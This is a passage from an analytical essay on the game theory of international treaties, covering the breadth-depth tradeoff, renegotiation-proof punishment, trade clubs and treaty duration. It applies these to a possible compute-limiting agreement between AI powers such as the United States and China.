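All these membership models assume that countries keep their promises. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly do and seldom need the threat of sanctions. In their view, violations usually result from ambiguous wording, a government's limited capacity, or social and economic changes outside its control. They recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and greater transparency.

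Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that countries generally comply with treaties but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect countries to violate. If most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway, governments will comply with or without sanctions, and their compliance doesn't show whether they would comply with a more demanding treaty that lacked sanctions.

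They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each set a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. As the treaty's tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

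Having only two parties doesn't guarantee a deep treaty. Two countries can always cooperate fully in Barrett's game, but the countries in that game are almost perfectly patient. If cheating becomes much more tempting as an agreement gets deeper, two less patient countries may have to settle for a shallower one.

Downs and colleagues cite several arms control treaties as examples of shallow agreements with good compliance. SALT II, between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Some later treaties were much deeper. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent.

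Downs and colleagues discount these later treaties because the Soviet political system was collapsing, which makes past behaviour a poor guide to what would have happened without them. This argument is weaker for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Both that treaty and START began as agreements between two countries, the case in which Barrett's theory allows deep cooperation.

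They also dispute the claim that violations are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to blame on ambiguous wording. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of. More transparency might have helped, but only if the other parties had been willing to act on it.

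Trade is their best evidence that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Under the older trade rules, a country that broke them could veto retaliation. When governments agreed to much more demanding rules and created the World Trade Organization, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. But trade is not a public good, so while this example shows that enforcement and depth can grow together, it shows less clearly how to achieve this for a problem like climate change.

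Barrett thinks both sides of this dispute overlooked participation. Chayes and Chayes considered compliance separately from free riding, while Downs and colleagues treated the two as one problem. Barrett's membership game assumes that everything Chayes and Chayes claim about compliance is true, and the five-country treaty still ends up with only two members.

Perfect compliance doesn't raise the limit on full cooperation either. In the membership game, all *N* countries can cooperate fully only if *N* ≤ (*c* + *d*)/*d*. When *b* and *d* are equal, this is the same limit as in the repeated game, where countries can cheat. When *d* is larger than *b*, the membership game allows slightly more cooperation, but Barrett attributes this to there being no later period in which countries would have to carry out a penance.

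He admits that this doesn't show whether states comply out of habit or fear. The absence of sanctions doesn't show it either, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. But his argument means that a good compliance record is poor evidence that a treaty achieves much, because the countries with the strongest reasons to break it may never have joined.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members, which makes staying out costly, but the Kyoto Protocol has no comparable measure. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a new treaty would not be more effective just because it tightened Kyoto's emission limits. It would also have to enforce both participation and compliance, and he warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do that might lack credibility and legitimacy.

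## The case that a different punishment removes the tradeoff

In Barrett's repeated game, all the other members punish a violation by ceasing to restrain themselves for a period. The larger the treaty, the more they lose by doing this, and the more reason they have to forgive the violation instead. Several economists have replied that if only some members punished, those members could be better off punishing than forgiving even in a very large treaty, so the treaty might be both broad and deep.

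### Who can block forgiveness

These economists test their treaties for weak renegotiation-proofness. Mohr (2014) explains in *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements* that an agreement passes if no player can ever gain by being the only one to depart from it, and if no future it prescribes after one history is strictly better for every player than the future it prescribes after another.

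The threat of a penance therefore fails the test only if every member would gain from forgiving the violator. If one punisher does at least as well during the penance as it would by forgiving the violator, it can block forgiveness, even if everyone else wants it.

A treaty with more than two members can also have bystanders, members that neither broke the agreement nor carry out the punishment. Under the weak test, it doesn't matter that bystanders would rather forgive, as long as one punisher would not.

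### Punishment within a region

*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compared a single global treaty with two regional ones. If a country breaks its regional treaty, only the other members of that treaty suspend their restraint. According to Mohr, the paper found that two treaties can sustain more cooperation than one and leave every country better off.

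In the five-country example with *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, Barrett's limit allows a single treaty only two members. Suppose instead that there are two treaties with two members each. Four countries restrain themselves, and each gets 4 × 3 − 4 = 8. If one of them breaks its treaty, it gets 9. In the next period it does penance by restraining itself while its partner does not, so it gets 5. The partner gets 9 during the penance and would get 8 by forgiving, so it carries out the punishment.

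The partner benefits equally from the other region's restraint whether the partner punishes or forgives. Barrett's limit therefore applies to each treaty separately, so two treaties together can have twice as many members as one.

One drawback Mohr notes is that a violation harms the other region twice. In this example, its members get 5 instead of 8 during the violation and again during the penance. They would like the injured partner to forgive the violation, but they don't belong to the partner's treaty.

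Doubling the number of members also achieves little if the number was tiny. Osmani and Tol studied two coexisting agreements using the membership test, which involves no penance. According to a VoxEU column, they found that a second agreement helps noticeably when there are few countries but hardly at all when there are many. If only a handful of many countries sign one treaty, the number left outside is almost as large as the original total, and again only a handful of those will sign another. The column suggests negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters.

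With the payoffs in the five-country example, though, two hundred countries could form a hundred two-country treaties, and every country would restrain itself. A single treaty could achieve the same result by naming one punisher for each possible violator.

### A treaty with one punisher

*A climate agreement with full participation* (Froyn and Hovi 2008) describes a single treaty that every country can join but that limits how many of them punish a violation. The arithmetic below applies this idea to the five-country example and does not come from the paper.

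Suppose A violates the treaty. In the next period, A does penance by restraining itself, B punishes A by not restraining itself, and C, D and E restrain themselves as usual. After that, all five restrain themselves.

| | Full restraint | A violates | A does penance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (violator)** | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| **B (punisher)** | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| **C, D and E (bystanders)** | 11 | 8 | 8 |

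A gains 1 from the violation and loses 3 in the next period, so it has no reason to violate the treaty if 3δ ≥ 1, that is, if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. If A refuses to do penance, it gets 9 instead of 8 but still owes the penance one period later, so it again gains 1 and then loses 3. A bystander that stops restraining itself becomes the next violator and faces the same loss.

B gets 12 by punishing and would get 11 by forgiving, so it blocks forgiveness. The treaty passes the weak test with five members, whereas Barrett's limit allows two. B's 12 is also the most any country can get in one period, so unless countries can pay one another, no alternative could make all five better off during the penance.

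Adding members barely changes the calculation. With 200 countries, each gets 596 under full restraint. During a penance, the punisher gets 597 and every other country gets 593. The minimum discount factor is still only 1/3.

The size of the treaty doesn't matter here because none of the gains or losses depends on *N*. Suppose there are *m* punishers and *b* equals *d*. Each punisher saves *c* by dropping its own restraint and loses *md* because all *m* of them have done so, so it is willing to punish as long as *m* is no more than *c*/*d*. The violator gained *c* − *d* from the violation and loses *md* in the penance.

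But the number of punishers does depend on how much a country gives up by restraining itself. Take 200 countries with *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, which each gain 51 from full restraint. With a one-period penance, the treaty needs 149 punishers and a discount factor of at least 148/149, or about 0.993. During the penance, the 50 bystanders go from gaining 51 each to losing 98 each. Mohr reports that in Froyn and Hovi's model a discount factor of 0.95 is enough for any number of countries, but that can't be true for all payoffs.

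Using few punishers also makes the punishment mild. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies a public goods game with a fixed number of periods and finds that punishments deter less when some players keep cooperating, because the violator can keep free riding on them. In the 200-country treaty with one punisher, a country that broke the treaty and never did penance would get 594 per period, only 2 less than if it had complied. The temptation to violate is smaller, at 1, so the threat deters violations in the model, but a real government could easily get such a close calculation wrong.

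A punisher that earns more by punishing than by cooperating also has a reason to accuse others of violations that never happened. This problem doesn't come up in these models, because every country can see what the others did.

### When countries choose how much to cut

In the examples so far, a country either restrains itself or does not. Asheim and Holtsmark let countries choose any level of emissions and found that countries that are patient enough can sustain a fully efficient treaty that includes everyone. The punishment for a violation lasts one period, during which the violator makes its full cuts while about half of the countries make smaller cuts.

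The payoffs from the earlier emissions examples show how patient the countries have to be. In those examples, cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 and is worth *q* to every country, so a country acting alone cuts one unit. With 200 countries, the best outcome is for each to cut 200 units, which gives each country benefits of 40,000 at a cost of 20,000.

A violator that cuts only one unit saves 19,999.5 in costs and loses 199 in benefits, for a gain of 19,800.5. During its penance, 100 other countries stop cutting altogether, and the violator loses 100 × 200 = 20,000 in benefits. The threat therefore deters it if the discount factor is at least 0.99. Each punisher saves 20,000 in costs and loses 20,000 in benefits, so it gains nothing by forgiving.

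The penance is harshest when half the countries punish. If more did, each would have to reduce its cuts by less, because otherwise it would rather forgive. If fewer did, each could reduce its cuts by more, but the total reduction would be smaller.

The 0.99 matches the threshold for 200 countries that Mohr reports from Asheim and Holtsmark's paper. He adds that at a discount factor of 0.95, the treaty can achieve less than 20 percent of the efficient cuts. So the tradeoff between depth and breadth returns when countries are less patient, but it is much milder. In the example above, each country can cut about 39 units at a discount factor of 0.95, for a total of almost 8,000. In the membership game with the same payoffs, three countries sign and total cuts are 206, compared with 200 without a treaty.

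Slower responses to violations make these thresholds harder to meet. A government that discounts the future by 1 percent a year has a discount factor of 0.99 if it can respond within a year. If responding takes five years, the factor falls to 0.95, and the deepest treaty the government can keep with 199 others shrinks by four fifths.

Greenhouse gases also accumulate, which these models leave out. Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann (2012), in *An international agreement with full participation*, added a stock of gas that decays over time. They again found treaties that include every country and pass the weak test, and concluded that such treaties are easier to reach for long-lived gases than for short-lived ones.

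### Making the violator do the others' share

In all these plans, restraint falls during the punishment, so bystanders suffer. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a strategy called Linear Compensation that keeps total restraint constant. The violator must do more in the next period, and everyone else does correspondingly less.

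They illustrate it with three gardeners, Alice, Berta and Celia, who each farm part of a plot and share the carrots equally. Suppose each has agreed to contribute 10 units of work. After each period, a gardener's new obligation is

target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

If Berta contributes only 4, her shortfall is 6 and the average shortfall is 2. With a factor of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, Berta owes 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 2) = 16 in the next period, while Alice and Celia owe 10 + 1.5 × (0 − 2) = 7 each. The total is still 30. Once Berta has contributed 16, everyone goes back to 10.

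Alice and Celia both prefer this to forgiving Berta, so no bystander loses from the punishment. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no player or group of players gains by departing from the strategy. They also prove that the strategy is strongly renegotiation-proof, meaning that it passes the weak test and that no other agreement that passes the test offers everyone something better after a violation.

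The paper contrasts this punishment with the Kyoto Protocol's, which required a country that missed its target to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. Because Kyoto didn't reduce other countries' obligations to match, total cuts would have exceeded the best level, giving the parties a reason to renegotiate.

Linear Compensation avoids Barrett's limit because it is played in a different game. In Barrett's model, each country's share is already full restraint, so a country doing penance can't take over anyone else's share. Heitzig and colleagues assume that countries can contribute any amount and that each extra unit costs every country the same. An efficient market in emission permits would have this effect, because a violator could buy the extra cuts from whoever can make them most cheaply. They also assume that everyone knows the best total contribution and sees what each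 country contributes, and that the countries have already agreed how to divide the total.

The strategy looks less gentle if the violator refuses to cooperate. If Berta contributes nothing period after period, her obligation rises from 10 to 20 to 30, while Alice's and Celia's each fall from 10 to 5 to 0. In the next period, Alice and Celia owe −5 each, which in a climate treaty means emitting more than they would have without the treaty. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that very large obligations could cause problems in practice, although these arise only after a very large violation.

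### Whether bystanders have a say

In the appendix to his 1998 paper, Barrett considered a punishment by only some of the members, but rejected it because it harms the bystanders. In the five-country example, C, D and E each get 8 during A's penance and 11 if B forgives, so each loses 3 from B's punishment, the same as A.

He requires that no country other than the violator would prefer forgiveness, so a single country that prefers to forgive is enough to cancel the penance. Under the weak test, the penance survives if even one country prefers to punish. Bystanders always prefer to forgive, so the only punishment that can meet his requirement is one that every member except the violator carries out, and that brings back his original limit.

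Barrett concedes his requirement may be too strong, so he tries another. If the countries other than the violator can pay one another, their combined payoff is what matters. For B, C, D and E, it is 12 + 3 × 8 = 36 during the penance and 4 × 11 = 44 if they forgive. If the three bystanders each pay B 1 to forgive, they get 10 each and B gets 14, so all four do better. C could even do this alone by paying B 2 and keeping 9.

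Barrett shows that the combined payoff is always highest when either none of these countries punishes or all of them do. With payments, the countries would therefore abandon a plan with one punisher and forgive the violation. A gets 12 from its violation and returns to 11 in the next period, so it gains by violating.

But this calculation leaves A out of the bargaining. If countries can pay one another, B could demand the money from A instead. Suppose A pays B 2 to cancel the penance. A then gets 9, B gets 13 and the bystanders get 11, so everyone is better off than during the penance. A still loses 2 after gaining 1, which deters it if its discount factor is at least 1/2. Mohr describes a model by Baliga and Evans (2000) in which such fines support a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement.

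So payments undermine the treaty only if the bystanders pay. A would try to make them pay by refusing to pay itself and waiting for C to lose patience. C would have to consider that A will probably violate the treaty again if others pay for its violations. Barrett's argument works best when everyone believes the violation is a one-off.

Game theorists also disagree about how much power one punisher should have. Abreu and colleagues (1993), whose paper Mohr reviews, object that requiring unanimity gives any single player too much bargaining power. They propose judging an agreement by how badly a player fares under its harshest punishment. This standard doesn't clearly favour Barrett, since the worst anyone faces under the one-punisher plan is a single period at 8.

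Barrett himself used the weak test in *Consensus Treaties*. According to Mohr, the paper also shows that no treaty with full participation survives if the punishment must maximise the members' combined payoff.

Climate models with more realistic countries also give mixed results on how large a stable coalition can be. *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse* finds that with one round of renegotiation, only a coalition of China and the United States is renegotiation-proof. More frequent renegotiation allows larger coalitions early in the game, because members can punish a defector, but a coalition of all countries remains unstable. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* assumes that governments foresee how others will respond when they decide whether to join or leave. It finds much larger coalitions than the usual membership test does, and these are robust to renegotiation.

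Treaty law gives some support to the weak test. Governments can reopen a treaty whenever they like, as Barrett says, but an amendment generally binds only the parties that accept it. If the treaty gave B the right to suspend its restraint, the others could not simply take that right away by a vote. The World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation likewise lets the injured member block forgiveness.

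But legal rights may not matter much when B's punishment harms C, D and E as much as it harms A. C, D and E could offer B money or threaten to withhold something else it wants. The pressure would be even greater in the 200-country emissions example, where a penance wipes out the entire gain of 99 bystanders for a period and the punishers only break even.

A treaty with few punishers can therefore hold only if its members settle in advance who punishes whom, and if the punishers can resist everyone who wants them to stop. Barrett's limit applies only if the other members can agree after a violation to let the violator off without a penalty, and without fearing that it will do the same again. With only two countries there are no bystanders, and both sides of the debate agree that full cooperation can last.

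## The case that trade measures, payments and flexible terms loosen the tradeoff

In the models discussed so far, countries reward or punish one another mainly by changing how much they restrain themselves. Governments can also trade with and pay each other, and decide what a treaty requires of each member and how long it lasts. If these instruments work, the tradeoff between depth and breadth depends partly on how negotiators design a treaty.

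### Trade measures

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, distinguishes internal from external penalties. An internal penalty uses only the moves of the original game, as when countries punish a polluter by polluting more. An external penalty uses another relationship between the countries, such as trade.

Even a small external penalty can be enough to keep a country in a treaty. When all five countries in the earlier example restrain themselves, each gets 11, and a country that leaves gets 12. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4. A country that leaves then faces four restrictions and gets 12 − 1.6 = 10.4, so it prefers to stay. If the restriction also lowers each member's payoff by 0.4, members still lose much less than the 8 each would lose by ending restraint. That makes the threat to restrict trade easier to believe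 than a threat to end restraint, though members might still drop the restrictions if they didn't expect the outsider to come back.

The penalty is weaker when the treaty has few members. With two members, an outsider gets 5.2 by staying out and 5 by joining, so the treaty can stop growing at two. With three, an outsider gets 7.8 by staying out and 8 by joining. A minimum participation clause solves this. If the treaty and its sanctions take effect only once four countries have signed, a country risks nothing by signing early, so all five sign and no one has to restrict trade.

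Nordhaus proposes a club whose members keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Small tariffs can benefit the countries that levy them, so members can gain by punishing outsiders and don't have to emit more.

He calculates whether the United States would gain by joining if the carbon price were $25 a ton and all other high-income countries had joined. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of the difference comes from what the United States would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and that gain would disappear if everyone joined. But the club could still hold together, because if every other region were a member and the tariff were only 2 percent, staying out would cost the United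 States about $10 billion a year, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

Nordhaus then tested different carbon prices and tariffs in a model of 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 percent or more brought in all or nearly all regions. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions out. With medium tariffs, so many stayed out that the global average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target.

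If every region took part, a price of $50 would cut emissions by 36 percent and a price of $100 by 72 percent. The club can get many regions to join a moderately deep treaty but has trouble doing so for a very deep one, because joining becomes much more expensive as the target rises while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but countries that expect to stay out have little reason to agree. He also warns that the proposal could endanger the world trading system. Eichner and Pethig (2015) model a harsher measure, a threat to embargo free riders, and find that it can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much countries differ. In some cases the threat would hold a global treaty together, but the members would not want to carry it out.

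### Access to chips and models

For AI, the closest equivalent to market access is access to advanced chips and models. A few countries dominate the supply of chips. American companies design most of the leading ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) includes export controls among the tools governments can use to slow the spread of AI discoveries.

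Denying access to models would be a weaker penalty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. A country that lost access to American models could use Chinese ones instead, unless China had also joined the treaty.

A chip embargo also lacks the revenue that makes Nordhaus's tariff attractive to the countries that impose it. They give up sales and encourage the excluded country to develop its own chips. The embargo may still be worth these losses if it slows a rival down. But the rival may then expect the embargo to continue even if it joins the treaty, which would leave it no reason to join.

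An embargo would also do the most harm to countries with no chip industry, which are the least likely to build a dangerous system on their own. It would put less pressure on China, which makes some of its own chips.

Finke describes proposals for a stronger penalty, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. For the analysis, Finke assumes that countries lack this power and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

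### Payments and shared technology

Payments can bring in countries that gain little from a treaty. Suppose the fifth country in the example gets only 1 from each country's restraint, while the other four still get 3. Its own restraint costs it 4 and brings it 1, so it loses 3. If the other four each pay it 1 to restrain, it gains 1 overall, and each of them is 2 better off.

But like the donors in Barrett's biodiversity example, each of the four would like the others to pay. Payments therefore replace one free-rider problem with another, which may be easier to solve if there are few donors.

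Nordhaus excludes payments from his model because members might never settle on how to divide the gains. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose a split that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can go on without end. The example depends on letting a majority impose a new split, so a treaty that required unanimous consent would be less prone to this problem. Eichner and Pethig even find cases in which payments among members make the threat of an embargo credible.

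Stafford and Trager argue in a preliminary paper that the leading country in an AI race could not use cash to get a country behind it to stop. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the other country to catch up. If it paid everything at once, the other country could take the money and keep racing. Both countries can foresee this, so they would not make a deal.

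Stafford and Trager suggest that the leading country could instead share some of its discoveries in exchange for the trailing country giving up the most dangerous research. They model two countries that build up knowledge over time, without knowing when either will reach a decisive breakthrough. Research brings benefits along the way, but some new technologies turn out to harm both countries. Because the trailing country keeps learning, it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Such bargains can work even if neither country can monitor the other perfectly.

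But they don't always work. When the prize for winning is large, the countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the country behind is too far back, for example, it can't put enough pressure on the leader to get a deal. We can't tell from the model whether a seven-month lead falls in that range, because Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure research in practice.

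Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They attribute part of this success to civilian assistance and to the protection that nuclear powers offer their allies. They also note that some critics worry the assistance helped to spread weapons technology.

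A similar AI treaty could offer useful technology in return for restraint and inspections. But discoveries that make an AI system more useful may also make it more dangerous. The knowledge that lets a country punish a leading country for breaking its promise would also help the punishing country attempt a breakout of its own.

### Different obligations for different members

Some treaties require every member to meet the same standard. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) describes a model in which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) showed how this can create a tradeoff between how many countries join and how strict the standard is. Suppose eleven countries each prefer a different limit on pollution, from country 1, the strictest, to country 11, the loosest. In a simplified version of the model, members choose one limit by majority vote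 and settle on the preference of the country in the middle. That is country 6 if all eleven join, but country 3 if only the five strictest join, which makes the treaty deeper.

Gilligan argues that the tradeoff disappears if members can have different limits, because the treaty can then let a reluctant country pollute more without raising the others' limits. In his model, one country proposes a limit for each country it invites, and the treaty takes effect only if all of them accept.

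In his example, four countries would each choose a pollution level of 1 without a treaty, and a fifth would choose 2. Country 1 makes the proposal.

| | No treaty | Treaty without country 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 1** | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| **Countries 2, 3 and 4, each** | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| **Country 5** | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| **Total pollution** | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

When country 5 joins, it makes the smallest percentage cut, but countries 2, 3 and 4 accept deeper cuts because they benefit from country 5's cut.

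Country 5 would still rather stay out while the other four go ahead. It joins because its refusal would block the whole treaty. Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption is a limitation. The other four would be much better off with a treaty among themselves than with none, so if they could drop the unanimity rule, country 5 could refuse and expect them to go ahead, as the outsiders do in Barrett's membership game.

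Gilligan also assumes that members punish a violation by all going back to their old pollution levels for a time. He doesn't ask whether they would rather forgive it, and Barrett's limit arises because they might. The countries in Barrett's models are identical, so a common standard suits them all equally, but they still can't sustain a treaty that is both deep and broad. Giving countries different obligations can resolve disagreement over the standard, but it leaves the free-rider problem in place.

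Flexible terms also make negotiations more complicated. Nordhaus thinks that the separate national targets in the Kyoto Protocol encouraged countries to fight over who got the larger allowance, so he prefers a single carbon price. But countries disagree about that price too. In one of his calculations, South Africa would do best with a price of $9 a ton and the Middle East with $40. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every country the same terms wastes incentives on those that would have accepted less, while separate deals require more negotiation.

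Setting the same cap for every country on the computing power used to train AI systems holds back a country that already trains above the cap, but has no immediate effect on one that can't reach it. Countries far behind may therefore be willing to sign without special terms, while the leader may demand inspections or other assurances that those countries won't use the cap to catch up.

### Admitting members later

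A treaty with a single standard could start with a few committed countries and admit others over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predict that agreements that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. In the example with eleven countries, the five founders would adopt country 3's limit and admit country 6 only when it was willing to accept something close to that limit, so they would not have to weaken the treaty to let it in.

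Research on trade agreements offers some support for this idea. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups have trouble reaching deep initial agreements because their members want different things. They expect follow-up agreements to be free of this tradeoff.

But countries have a reason to meet a trade agreement's conditions for joining, because they miss out on its benefits until they do. A country outside a climate treaty already benefits from the members' cuts, so it may be happy to stay out forever. Gilligan adds that excluding reluctant countries gives up whatever cuts they would have been willing to make.

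An AI treaty that admitted members gradually would have the same problem unless members got something valuable, such as chips or shared technology. Waiting is also riskier if a country outside the treaty could catch up while the founders hold back.

### How long a treaty lasts

A treaty's length can affect how many countries join. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) explains the mechanism using a model in which countries can invest in green technology as well as cut emissions.

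Short-term treaties discourage investment. A country that has invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round of negotiations it gets a lower emissions limit than countries that invested less. Countries expect this, so they invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. A longer treaty gives them time to benefit from their investments before they negotiate again.

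If many countries join, the members prefer a long treaty. If some stay out, the members may prefer a short one, so that they can try again soon with more countries. A country that considers staying out must therefore expect a short treaty with less investment, which makes free riding less attractive. Carrying out this threat doesn't hurt the members, because they would want a short treaty anyway.

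*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) reports Battaglini and Harstad's finding that large, long-lasting treaties can form when a treaty does not regulate investment. A treaty that did regulate it could require countries to invest, so they would have less to fear from a short treaty. The mechanism also assumes that members will respect their emission limits for as long as the treaty lasts, so it addresses participation but not compliance.

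Colombo and colleagues themselves make a case for looser, shorter-lived treaties. As in Harstad's model of modest targets, members give only partial weight to one another's welfare, but here they can join or leave at any time. The less weight members give one another's welfare, the broader, shallower and shorter-lived the treaty is. The looser treaties produce more total welfare than tighter ones and leave no country worse off.

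In this model, contributions add to a lasting stock, so countries keep the benefits after the treaty ends. This assumption suits climate change, because greenhouse gases that countries never emit stay out of the atmosphere. A short pause in AI development would have much less lasting benefit unless countries used the time to make later systems safer.

### When limits on AI should end

Finke considers when countries should relax or end an agreement to limit frontier AI. The example is a cap on training compute signed by China and NATO members. A relaxation condition would allow countries to raise the cap, and a termination condition would end the agreement.

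Finke looked for precedents in earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including START, the NPT and the Paris Agreement. None listed specific achievements that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a country could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

The table shows how Finke rates five possible conditions. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether advanced AI has become safe enough to develop. Sovereignty is how much freedom countries keep to change their minds.

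| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent harm caused by AI systems | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single AI project shared by all countries | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

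Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the cap, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

This gives them time to learn, but a fixed end date also weakens the threat of punishment. In the two-country example with penance, a country that cheats in the final year escapes its penance unless the treaty is renewed. It gains 1 now by cheating and would lose 3 the next year by doing penance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat deters cheating only if the chance of renewal is at least 37 percent. Finke also warns that AI developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing to expand quickly. A country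 that wants to resume racing could also refuse an extension.

Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to train a system at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

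The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It had signed that treaty with the Soviet Union alone, but President George W. Bush justified the withdrawal by citing possible missile attacks from terrorists and rogue states.

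## The case that two AI powers escape the tradeoff

If the United States and China were the only members of a treaty and one of them broke it, the other would be the only member that could punish or forgive the violation.

Having one violator and one punisher also creates a symmetry that larger treaties lack. When A breaks the agreement, it advances while B restrains itself. During A's penance the roles reverse, so B gets exactly the payoff that tempted A. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint, B wants to carry out the punishment. If it is lower, B would rather forgive, but then A had no reason to break the agreement.

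The symmetry disappears as soon as more countries join. In the earlier ten-country example, a violator gets 27 by free riding on nine others, while each punisher gets only 3 by free riding on the violator.

So a large shared stake can't make a treaty between two identical countries fail Barrett's test, though it can make a treaty among 200 countries fail. Gan cites an older argument by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and notes that both would be true of a pause between two AI powers.

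Van Damme proved in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* that two patient players who can renegotiate can still sustain full restraint, or any other feasible outcome that gives each at least the payoff it can guarantee itself. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) then reported a general theorem that extends his observations beyond the prisoners' dilemma.

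### Penance with AI payoffs

Gan offers illustrative payoffs for two AI powers. Country A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, while a country that advances alone gets all of it. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

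Under mutual restraint, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. These numbers aren't estimates, and Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

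In Gan's game the outcomes are final, and a country that breaks out can't go back to restraint. In the calculations that follow, which are not Gan's, the countries instead face these payoffs repeatedly, and each learns after every period what the other did.

If the countries threaten to race forever after a violation, A gains 0.7 once by breaking out and loses 1.5 in every later period. This threat would deter A at any discount factor above about 0.32. But once A has broken out, each country would get 1.0 per period by racing and 2.5 by returning to restraint, so they would agree to drop the threat.

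Now suppose A owes one period of penance. B gets 3.2 while A serves it and would get only 2.5 by forgiving, so B refuses to forgive. A gains 0.7 from its breakout but loses 1.9 in the next period, when it gets 0.6 instead of 2.5. The penance deters A if 1.9δ ≥ 0.7, so the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.37.

A must also be willing to serve its penance. If it keeps advancing instead, it gets 1.0 rather than 0.6 in that period but loses 1.9 when it serves the penance a period later. It prefers to serve the penance at once if its discount factor is at least 0.21.

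This does not require much patience. A government that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would have a discount factor above 0.37 even if each period lasted nineteen years. Its discount factor is more likely to fall below that level because it doubts there will be a next period, for instance if a single breakout could permanently decide the contest.

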